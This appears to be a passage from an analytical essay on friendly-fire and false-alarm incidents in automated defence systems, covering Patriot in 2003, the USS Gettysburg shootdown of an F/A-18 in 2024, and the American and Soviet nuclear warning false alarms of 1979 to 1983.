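Despite his criticism, Hawley considers automatic fire clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which an enemy launches more ballistic missiles than operators can deal with one by one. In such an attack, a crew can do harm by trusting the machine too little, because operators who insist on checking every track may delay firing until it is too late to intercept.

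The arithmetic supports him. Suppose 12 missiles arrive together and one crew needs ten seconds to check each track. The crew would need 120 seconds to approve all 12 shots. If each missile has to be engaged within 40 seconds, the crew can approve only four shots and the other eight missiles get through, even if its judgment is perfect. More crews would help if they could divide the missiles between them without confusion.

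The defence of Al Udeid was on this scale. According to a Qatari general's account reported by Janes, Iran fired seven missiles, all of which the defenders shot down, and then another 12. They stopped 11 of those, and the other landed inside the base without causing losses. The battle shows that Patriot can cope with such an attack, but the general did not describe the engagement mode, so it is unclear how much automation contributed.

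A saturation attack also changes the balance between the two kinds of error, because a much larger share of the tracks is real. Hawley proposes "prudent use", in which crews would learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it, and would train on difficult cases instead of drills. This is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing in time that the situation has changed. Stark's crew left its gun in stand-by as an attack developed, and the tactical director near Karbala lost track of an automatic setting. Switching to automatic only when several missiles appear would not be safe on its own either. On the day after White's death, Echo's screen showed 15 missiles, all probably false.

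### Ding's case against the procurement system

Hawley believes that the way the Pentagon buys weapons makes these problems hard to correct. Ding extends this into a general explanation of military accidents, arguing that researchers focus too much on what crews and commanders do once a system is in service, and too little on decisions that contractors and procurement officials made years earlier.

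Ding mainly criticizes the "waterfall" model of software development, in which officials first write detailed requirements and engineers then design, build and test the system in sequence. Operators have little say until the late tests, when major changes are expensive. Ding argues that this leads to accidents in three ways: designers produce confusing controls, fail to discover how soldiers will use the system, and cannot easily correct the faults that testing exposes. As an example of bad controls, Hawley told him that an insect could change the settings on an early Patriot interface by landing on it. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

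Ding compares his theory with two older ones. According to "normal accidents" theory, failures in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly will sometimes combine in ways nobody can foresee. According to the theory of "high-reliability organisations", some groups, such as aircraft carrier crews, can run dangerous technology safely through experience and constant attention to small failures. To tell the theories apart, Ding looks for known faults that came from the development process and that better training could not have fixed. Patriot's poor IFF performance fits well, because exercises had repeatedly exposed it and nobody had fixed it.

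Ding concedes that White's death fits normal accidents theory best, because he thinks the false tracks arose from an unexpected interaction between radars that developers would have struggled to discover. He may be conceding too much to the rival theory. The interaction may have been unforeseeable when engineers designed the radar, but by April 2003 a battery in Jordan had encountered it, crews in Kuwait had reported it daily and a Raytheon employee had intervened to stop a launch. The Army and its contractor had weeks of warning but no quick way to turn the crews' reports into a correction, which is close to the failure of feedback that Ding describes.

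His theory also helps to explain the standby safeguard, which he does not discuss. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Commanders could not redesign the software in the middle of a war, so they used the launchers' standby setting to create such a chance. If operators had helped design the system, they might have asked for a proper pause between detecting a missile and firing at it.

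Ding's evidence has limits. Much of what he reports about Patriot comes from Hawley, so the two are not independent sources. All three accidents he studies involve waterfall development, which makes it hard to tell how much the method contributed. His one contrasting success is the planning software that the US Air Force used for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. But that software scheduled flights and did not fire missiles, and Ding doubts that continuous updates would suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

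Ding is also too quick to dismiss what better crews could have achieved. He argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule Patriot. That may be true of Echo, whose crew believed a missile was about to hit them. But Alpha's officers had the same software and orders to launch, and they saved the second F/A-18 by checking its flight data before deciding whether to fire.

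## USS Gettysburg and the Red Sea shootdown, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy lost another F/A-18 to an American missile, this time fired by one of its own ships, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg. The cruiser fired at two jets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The two men in the destroyed jet ejected and survived. A year later the Navy released a 152-page investigation, overseen by Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh. According to Air Force Times (2025), censors had blacked out many of its conclusions.

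Gettysburg was far better equipped than Vincennes had been. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* described it as the first ship of its class to complete a deep modernization, which included its air defences. Its crew had encrypted IFF, a data link called Link 16 on which friendly aircraft report their position and identity, and a network that pools radar data from several ships and aircraft, but all three had faults that December.

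### A plan the cruiser's crew did not know

The Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen, had been attacking ships in the Red Sea since late 2023. The carrier USS Harry S. Truman arrived about a week before the shootdown, and Gettysburg followed on 18 December. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group, which consisted of the carrier and its escorts.

The cruiser's crew had little practice working with the rest of the group. A ten-day joint exercise before the deployment shrank to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). In the 45 days before the shootdown, Gettysburg spent only seven with the group.

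On the evening of 21 December, Truman's aircraft struck Houthi targets in Yemen. Gettysburg's officers had not taken part in the planning, and not every unit had received the plan for defending the group against a response. The investigators found that people on watch in the cruiser's combat information centre did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. Link 16 then failed for about three hours.

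The Houthis responded earlier than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Fabey reported in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the strike group spent several hours fighting them off. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he called his superiors to object. By the end of the night, observers on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had landed.

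The mistaken belief that the jets were already on deck may have done as much harm as any electronic fault. A crew that thinks friendly jets have landed has less reason to look twice at an unidentified track and will tend to assume it is hostile.

### Two missiles in about a minute

Several things went wrong as the jets approached. The watch in the combat information centre changed, and the new operators did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). A helicopter was landing on Gettysburg, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble. The returning jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

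The jets' path may have encouraged the mistake. According to The Aviationist's *Let’s Examine the Pilots’ Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024), three aircraft were about 20 miles from the carrier, approaching it five miles apart, and Gettysburg was ten miles behind it. Aircraft normally land on a carrier from behind. If these jets were doing so, they were descending roughly towards the cruiser one after another, much as the Tornado had descended towards the Patriot radar in Kuwait.

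Gettysburg fired the first missile at 23:25 Greenwich time on 21 December, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The crew of the leading jet, which had been refuelling the others, thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected seconds before it hit. Within about a minute, the cruiser fired at a second jet. Its pilot dived and accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it before falling into the sea. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

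On the carrier, the strike group's lawyer noticed at 23:25 that tracks reported as missiles had friendly symbols. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the admiral, gave no order to cancel the engagement or cease fire.

An order from the carrier would have had to come within seconds to prevent the second launch. The investigators still concluded that the admiral should have stopped that shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Whether this was realistic depends partly on when the other pilots called for help. The pilots say they made their mayday calls before the second launch, but Business Insider places the calls after it. Any delay during the rest of the five minutes is harder to excuse, because Gettysburg could have fired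 at the third aircraft.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard. Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that somebody on the carrier announced over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard.

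Eyer also explains that a strike group works by "command by negation", in which a subordinate such as Gettysburg's captain acts on his own authority unless the admiral or the battle watch captain forbids it. In automation terms, Hodges was in the loop and the admiral's staff were on the loop, supervising a person instead of a machine. Gettysburg had fired both missiles before the staff understood the problem.

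### Who decided to fire

Hodges made the decision to fire. Press accounts of the investigation do not give Aegis's firing mode, but the investigators criticised the captain's "decision to engage". If an automatic rule had launched the missile, they would probably have criticised the rule or his choice to switch it on. The crew also held fire on the third aircraft. Gettysburg therefore looks like another false engagement with a person in the loop.

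The investigators found that people on watch across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They failed to challenge one another firmly enough, which the Navy calls a lack of "forceful backup". A shortage of time therefore doesn't fully explain the captain's decision, although Fortune (2024) noted on the day of the shootdown that Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide.

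### What a missing IFF reply was worth

During the deployment, the IFF had sometimes displayed old information, omitted replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted military code, or failed to match replies to tracks from the shared radar network. TWZ reports that the crew had not properly reported these failures up the chain of command. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

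This false belief changed the meaning of silence. Suppose that, among the tracks a ship has not yet identified, there is one missile for every ten friendly jets. A missile never answers an IFF query. The chance that a silent track is a missile then depends on how many of the friendly replies get through. (The figures are invented.)

| Friendly replies that reach the operator | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
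|---|---|
| 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% |

An operator who thinks the equipment is in the top row's state will treat silence as near proof of a missile. If it is actually in the bottom row's state, five out of six silent tracks are friendly. The operator reasons the same way in both cases and cannot detect the fault from silence alone. The crew could have learned of it by checking whether aircraft they knew to be friendly were showing up correctly, or from the watch they relieved.

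Station HYPO published Eyer's more detailed account of the faults in early 2025, well before the Navy's report. He relied on unnamed insiders, so his account calls for some caution, but the investigators later confirmed much of its outline, including the problems with IFF, Link 16 and the shared radar network. According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before any missile launch and will not fire at an aircraft that gives a correct Mode 5 reply. This is a sensible safeguard, but it allows the shot if no reply gets through, whatever the reason.

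Eyer wrote that the computer program connected to the IFF had three faults, which sometimes delayed Mode 5 replies, the positions that aircraft broadcast on Link 16, and reports from the ship's electronic-warfare operators. One of these operators had recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but he reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Another operator had received a correct IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar's coverage. When the radar found the jet again, somebody labelled it a missile.

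If this is right, three checks that seemed independent all depended on one program. The Patriot crews near Karbala had made a similar mistake when they treated two batteries as independent sources, although their radars were probably interfering with each other. Gettysburg's crew had more kinds of evidence, which should have protected them better, but all of it reached the captain through the same program. The operator who recognised the jet could have got around the fault by shouting, because speech did not pass through the program.

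Eyer also claimed that the Navy's engineers had known about the electronic-warfare fault since 2021 and had not told the ship about any of the three faults. Navy officials confirmed to TWZ that several faults in the Aegis software posed risks to crews in combat, and that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies and had started 15 training initiatives.

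DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees weapons tests, wrote in its annual entry for 2024, *Aegis Modernization Program*, that it had too little data to judge whether the Baseline 9 series of Aegis software was effective. It also reported continuing problems with the display software's stability and the main radar's reliability. A year later, after tests aboard a sister ship of Gettysburg, DOT&E still had these concerns. They were separate from the IFF fault and did not predict this shootdown, but they show that the Navy was using the software in combat before testers could say how well it worked.

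### The finding against the captain

The investigators found that Hodges's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. They also wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. In 1988 Fogarty had reached nearly the opposite verdict on Rogers of the Vincennes, who had also fired because of his crew's mistakes. Fogarty mainly asked whether the captain had acted sensibly on what he had been told, while the Gettysburg investigators also considered what the captain could have found out.

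The investigators' stricter standard gives a captain good reason to ask whether the equipment is working. It can also be unfair, because it is hard to ask about faults that nobody has mentioned. The investigators partly allowed for this, writing that earlier decisions, some beyond Hodges's control, had constrained him, and that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the strike group.

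Oddly, the Navy's official summary does not mention the electronics, even though the IFF had been failing for weeks. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup and a lack of cohesion across the group, all of them human failings.

It is unclear whether Hodges was disciplined. Air Force Times reported that he "was relieved" of command in January 2025, but in the Navy this can just mean a successor took over. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) quoted officials as saying the handover was on schedule, and The Washington Times described the end of a standard two-year tour. A senior officer said the Navy had taken "accountability actions" but felt no obligation to publish them. Aircrew from the strike group had meanwhile shared their accounts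 of the night with squadron mates, and the accounts reached social media. The investigators said the aircrew were upset at an apparent lack of accountability and feared another friendly fire incident could happen.

### How many targets the ships engaged

The two shots at friendly jets are hard to interpret without a count of the other shots. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the head of the Navy's surface forces, disclosed how much ammunition ships had used in the Red Sea over the previous 15 months, and TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* lists the figures.

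| Ammunition | Rounds fired |
|---|---|
| SM-2 missiles, the type Gettysburg fired at the jets | 120 |
| SM-6 missiles | 80 |
| SM-3 and Evolved Sea Sparrow missiles together | 20 |
| Five-inch gun shells | 160 |

*Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reported that ships fired these rounds in "380 separate engagements". The engagement count is probably a misunderstanding, because 380 is also the total number of missiles and shells, and crews often fire more than one round at a target. TWZ puts the number of Houthi drones and missiles engaged at more than 400, but that includes those engaged by aircraft and submarines.

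McLane also said that ships were using about two rounds for each incoming missile. If that holds for all 220 missiles, they were fired at roughly 110 targets. Two of those targets were the friendly jets, a little under 2 per cent of the total. Measured against all 400 Houthi targets, the figure is about half a per cent. Both figures are far below the 18 per cent for Patriot in 2003.

A fair comparison of how well Aegis and Patriot crews recognised friendly aircraft would need the number of friendly flights that came within reach of American ships in the Red Sea, which McLane did not give. The tenfold difference does not show that Aegis crews were ten times better, because the Houthis sent far more targets than the nine missiles that Patriot engaged.

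Crews with Aegis repeatedly stopped real attacks. The destroyer USS Spruance alone shot down three ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and seven drones during its deployment. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region by the end of 2025, so Gettysburg's crew may not be typical. Eyer argues that the crew was below standard from the start. In his account, the ship's performance in training before the deployment would have failed 20 years earlier, but it passed because the Navy had too few cruisers to hold one back.

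### Are Navy crews more cautious than Army crews?

Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. In *Army of None* (2018), he contrasted the Army's habit of trusting Patriot with the Navy's cautious use of Aegis, in which commanders decide in advance how much the computer may do and stay closely involved. Hawley's findings about Patriot training before 2003 fit Scharre's description of the Army.

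The Gettysburg case supports the Navy half in one respect, because the captain evidently kept the decision to fire even after hours of attacks that might have tempted a crew to let the computer take over. The Navy has also become much faster at learning from each battle. McLane said specialists needed about 40 days to analyse the data from the first Red Sea engagement, but only about 48 hours by early 2025. By contrast, the Patriot battalion that shot down Nathan White's F/A-18 had no working recorders.

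But the caution Scharre describes applies mainly to letting the computer fire, and a crew can be strict about that while trusting the computer's information too much. Gettysburg's watch team assumed that IFF and Link 16 were working, just as Patriot crews had assumed that their system's classifications were right, so the two services differed little in this respect. The Navy also sent the cruiser into combat with very little of the joint training that a careful commander would need to recognize unreliable information.

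Another weakness of the comparison is that Scharre wrote before Aegis crews had been through a long missile campaign. Patriot's reputation came from a war, while the Navy's came mostly from peacetime operations and exercises. The main exception was Vincennes, whose crew did not act cautiously. A service with excellent habits in training can lose some of them when its crews are tired, its ships are scarce and its plans change during the night.

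Comparing such systems by their number of victims also requires knowing who fired. Early official statements blamed Kuwaiti air defences for the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, but later reports pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. Counting the jets as Patriot shootdowns would raise the system's total from two in 2003 to five, but if the pilot shot them down, a missile battery's software played no part in the error.

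## False alarms of nuclear attack: 1979, 1980 and 1983

Nuclear warning systems pose the same problem as Patriot and Aegis on a far larger scale. Officers have minutes to judge whether missiles on a screen are real, and responding to a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Every alarm so far has been false. Declassified papers and a Senate report show in detail how American officers recognised several false alarms in 1979 and 1980. There is much less evidence about the most famous Soviet false alarm, in September 1983.

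### How missile warning works

The American missile warning system had sensors to detect missiles, computers to analyse the data and pass it on, and four command posts where officers judged what it meant, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The central post was NORAD, the joint American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The other three were Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, the Pentagon's command centre, and that centre's backup.

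Satellites would detect an attack first, from the heat of the missiles' engines. Ground radars would detect the missiles later, once they had climbed above the horizon. The times below combine Hart and Goldwater's figures with those in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

| Stage | Approximate time left before impact |
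|---|---|
| A missile leaves its silo in the Soviet Union | 30 minutes |
| Satellites report the launch | 25 to 30 minutes |
| Early-warning radars report the missile | 15 minutes |
| Radars report a missile from a submarine near the coast | 3 to 7 minutes |

Launch on warning means ordering nuclear retaliation on this evidence, before any warhead has landed. It appeals to planners because missiles in silos are easy targets, and a country that waits may lose them. But Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, points out that the procedures for judging a warning and responding to it have to be almost automatic. There may therefore be no time to notice that the alarm is false. A president who has a few minutes to decide, based on a computer's summary, formally makes the decision but can contribute little to it.

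The main protection against false alarms is independent confirmation, a rule that two kinds of sensor must detect an attack before anyone acts. A satellite detects heat and a radar detects echoes from a solid object, so whatever causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. Waiting for the radars takes about half of a land-based missile's flight and leaves roughly 15 minutes to decide. If a submarine fires from close to the coast, there is hardly any time to wait for confirmation.

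Officers at the four posts compared their evidence in conference calls. The lowest level, a missile display conference, involved only duty officers. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but none had taken place when Hart and Goldwater wrote. In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, the posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 more about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference.

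| Date | What appeared to be happening | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A submarine had fired a missile towards the Oregon coast | A radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack was under way | Test data had entered NORAD's computers |
| 15 March 1980 | One of four Soviet missiles might be heading for North America | Soviet submarine forces were training |
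| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles were on their way | A chip had failed in NORAD's communications equipment |

The first of these alarms came from a single radar. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a military aide at the White House, at four in the morning. Odom told his superior in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported the missile "with high confidence" and predicted that it would land 150 nautical miles out to sea. Empty ocean was an odd target for a surprise attack. Odom still found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

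### The test data of November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack, with 1,400 missiles according to a National Security Archive headline.

The 1979 warnings came from a simulation. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, and Forden repeats this version in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live warning display. Smith writes in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, a US military account, that testers had meant to use an offline backup but ran the scenario on the operational system. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

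Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained in a secret memo to President Jimmy Carter how officers had caught the error (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Some sensors sent their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon as well as to NORAD, and within 60 seconds officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that this data did not match NORAD's. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles in flight, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The officers had judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

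The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes instead of six. It counts from the appearance of the test data until NORAD said it was confident there was no attack, so the two figures may cover different intervals. Either would have been too long if a nearby submarine had launched a missile.

During the alarm, at least ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though Carter was not on board. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces were alerted. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert of any nuclear force. But Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft, and Forden writes that launch centres for Minuteman missiles received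 a preliminary warning. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, but he also had reason to defend his department. He may not have counted a preliminary warning as a higher alert.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about it at the time particularly worried him. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, privately shared some of this concern, writing that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that his colleagues' complacency disturbed him.

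Brown assured Carter in his memo that a recurrence was now impossible, because nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating it and warning everyone concerned. Within four months, test data had twice entered the warning system as real, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a radar computer treated a simulated target as real. The next day, during another test, someone at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. No forces reacted to either error. A general was monitoring each test at NORAD, and the testers had notified users of the second one 72 hours ahead. The new rule had failed to keep test data out of the system, but it did ensure that people knew the data came from tests.

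### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's duty officers telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any missiles. SAC still ordered its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then SAC's display showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched missiles.

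The error came from the messages NORAD used to check its communication lines. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages changed some of the zeros to twos at random, and did so differently for different posts. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers could not see the error that was alarming the other posts.

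According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts realised within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers changed in ways no real attack would produce, and the figures differed between posts. The two senators concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly even though the equipment had failed.

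They are right about the outcome, but a computer could have made the officers' most useful check, which was to compare NORAD's summary with the sensors' direct reports. Nobody had programmed one to make that comparison before sounding an alarm.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered standard precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off. It took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

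NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time the president's airborne command post did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). A smaller version of the fault had already appeared on 28 May.

Engineers eventually blamed a 46-cent chip, although Brown told a surprised Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and a check that they matched the incoming data. It also changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. SAC began requiring independent confirmation before readying its bombers and tankers, a much smaller decision than a nuclear launch. Under the new rule, it would wait until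 NORAD expressed confidence in a warning or direct sensor data arrived, according to a Joint Staff paper in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*.

One of the best-known stories about these alarms probably dates from June 1980, although writers often place it in November 1979. Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA, recounted that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the call to 9 November 1979, but that day's alarm came later in the morning. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June much better, and a chip that turned zeros into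 twos could easily produce 2,200. But Gates also mentions exercise tapes, which fit November, so he may have merged the two alarms.

Hart and Goldwater raised a harder problem than the chip when they asked whether the officers could have recognised a real attack that began while they were looking for the fault. There had been "an air of confusion" after the officers decided that the data were false, and officers who have just dismissed one warning may be slow to believe the next. The senators also wanted one commander to judge whether an attack was under way and another to manage the response. Giving both jobs to SAC would have been convenient, but its commander would then have been assessing the evidence for a response he would himself manage.

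Critics thought officials drew too much comfort from the outcome. According to the National Security Archive, the Stanford professor Scott Sagan argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the same false data had arrived during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own. A Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

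### Why even a good alarm is probably false

The value of a warning depends on how likely an attack was before the warning arrived. Bayes' rule calculates that value from the earlier probability, how often the alarm would sound during an attack, and how often it would sound without one.

The 147 possible threats that Hart and Goldwater reported over 18 months come to about 100 a year. Suppose the chance of an attack in an ordinary year is 1 in 1,000. (Nobody knows the true figure. This one is invented, as are the error rates below.) In a thousand such years, officers would evaluate about 100,000 harmless detections and one real attack. Suppose also that a satellite system correctly reports 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly reports an attack for 1 per cent of harmless detections. It would give, on average, about 1,000 false alarms and 0.99 true ones.

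chance that an alarm is real = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1 per cent

The system correctly classifies 99 per cent of what it detects, but 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false because harmless detections far outnumber real attacks. Patriot faced a similar imbalance in 2003, when friendly sorties outnumbered missiles.

A radar system that is just as accurate as the satellites, and whose mistakes are independent of theirs, would confirm 1 per cent of the 1,000 false alarms, which is 10, and 99 per cent of the true ones, which is 0.98.

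chance that a confirmed alarm is real = 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 10) ≈ 9 per cent

The table also covers a severe crisis, in which an attack is a hundred times more likely, and two other things the second system might do.

| Evidence | Chance of a real attack in ordinary times | Chance in a severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The first system reports an attack | 0.1% | 9% |
| An independent second system also reports it | 9% | 91% |
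| An independent second system detects nothing | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| The second system reports it too, but repeats 80% of the first one's false alarms | 0.1% | 11% |

When a second, independent sensor confirms an alarm in ordinary times, the chance of an attack rises about 90-fold, but the alarm is still probably false. In a crisis, the same two reports would convince almost anyone that the attack was real. The difference comes entirely from a political judgment, which neither sensor can provide.

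A second warning system may be most useful when it detects nothing, because that casts doubt on an alarm from the first. Officers ended both American alarms that began in NORAD's computers by checking the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. Something similar may have happened in Russia in January 1995, when radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket resembled an American submarine missile. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase that linked him to his military advisers. Forden infers that the Russian satellites must have reassured him, because they still covered the American missile fields and would have shown no mass launch.

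The bottom row of the table describes systems that share a weakness. In November 1979 several command posts showed the same attack, but their agreement was little evidence that it was real, because they all got their data from NORAD's computer. Two Patriot batteries near Karbala later misled their crews in a similar way.

Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that an alarm is real justifies a response that is easy to reverse, because the harm from missing a real attack would be enormous. Bomber crews can start their engines on a weak warning and stop them ten minutes later, but nobody can call back a nuclear missile once it is launched.

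### How sunlight fooled the Oko satellites

The Soviet Union's first warning satellites were called Oko, Russian for "eye". Forden explains that American satellites looked down at the whole surface of the Earth, while Oko satellites looked towards its edge, where a missile that had climbed five or ten miles would appear as a bright plume against the blackness of space. This view allowed Soviet engineers to use simpler sensors. It should also have prevented some false alarms, because sunlight reflecting off clouds or snow near the edge has to pass through a lot of air before it reaches the satellite.

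According to Podvig, a Russian specialist on nuclear forces, each satellite followed an elongated orbit between about 600 and 39,700 kilometres above the Earth, which it completed twice a day. It could detect a missile against the background of space only when the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the missile. Each satellite was in that position for about six hours a day, so continuous cover of the American missile bases required at least four. The full design had nine, which allowed several to watch the same bases at once and made it less likely that direct sunlight or reflections from clouds would blind them all.

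The designers had planned for the sun blinding the satellites, but on 26 September 1983 the computer misidentified reflected sunlight as missiles. It was just after midnight in Moscow and still daylight in the American West. According to Forden, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the satellite. The autumn equinox had just passed, and this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service the year before. Podvig attributes the false alarm to software that could not handle the sun's reflections properly.

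From 1984 the Soviet Union also kept an Oko satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stayed above the same point on the equator. Forden thinks the purpose was to get a second angle of view, free of glare. Podvig emphasises reliability, since a single satellite in that position could cover the bases all day. Both may be right, but two satellites of the same design are less independent than a satellite and a radar, because their sensors and software could have the same faults even if sunlight affects them at different hours.

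### Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' control centre south-west of Moscow. The system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov later described a bright red screen and an alarm "loud enough to raise a dead man from his grave", according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. He decided the alarm was false.

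He gave several reasons, including the number of missiles. He had learned to expect a huge strike that would overwhelm Soviet forces, and he said, "You can do little damage with just five missiles." His reasoning was sound and matched that of Soviet planners. The warning system's main task was to detect a mass attack, and the military was confident that enough weapons would survive a small attack for it to retaliate. But the argument depended on luck, because reflections could also have produced more false launches. Forden thinks that hundreds of them might have led the Soviet Union to fire.

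Petrov also distrusted the new system, which had a poor record. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The early satellites were also designed to self-destruct if they lost contact with ground control, and 11 of the first 31 did. This record is a good reason to assume a higher error rate than the designers would have claimed, though it doesn't prove that any particular alarm was false.

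Petrov's third reason, that ground radars had not confirmed the launches, is weaker than it sounds. A missile from the United States would be below a Soviet radar's horizon for much of its flight. American radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a 30-minute flight, and Soviet ones are unlikely to have done much better. Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he reported the false alarm after two minutes, according to the PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020). At that point the radars would have detected nothing even if the missiles had been real. The Soviet Union had built over-the-horizon radars to detect launches directly, but Podvig writes that they never played a significant role. The lack of radar detections would have become strong evidence only about 15 minutes later, when it could have helped his superiors more than him.

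Petrov is not the only source for the alarm. Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded Soviet missile defence units, made it public in 1993, and Podvig dates a serious software failure of the same kind to 1983. But the number of missiles, the scene in the bunker, the timing of Petrov's call and especially his reasons come mainly from interviews he gave years later.

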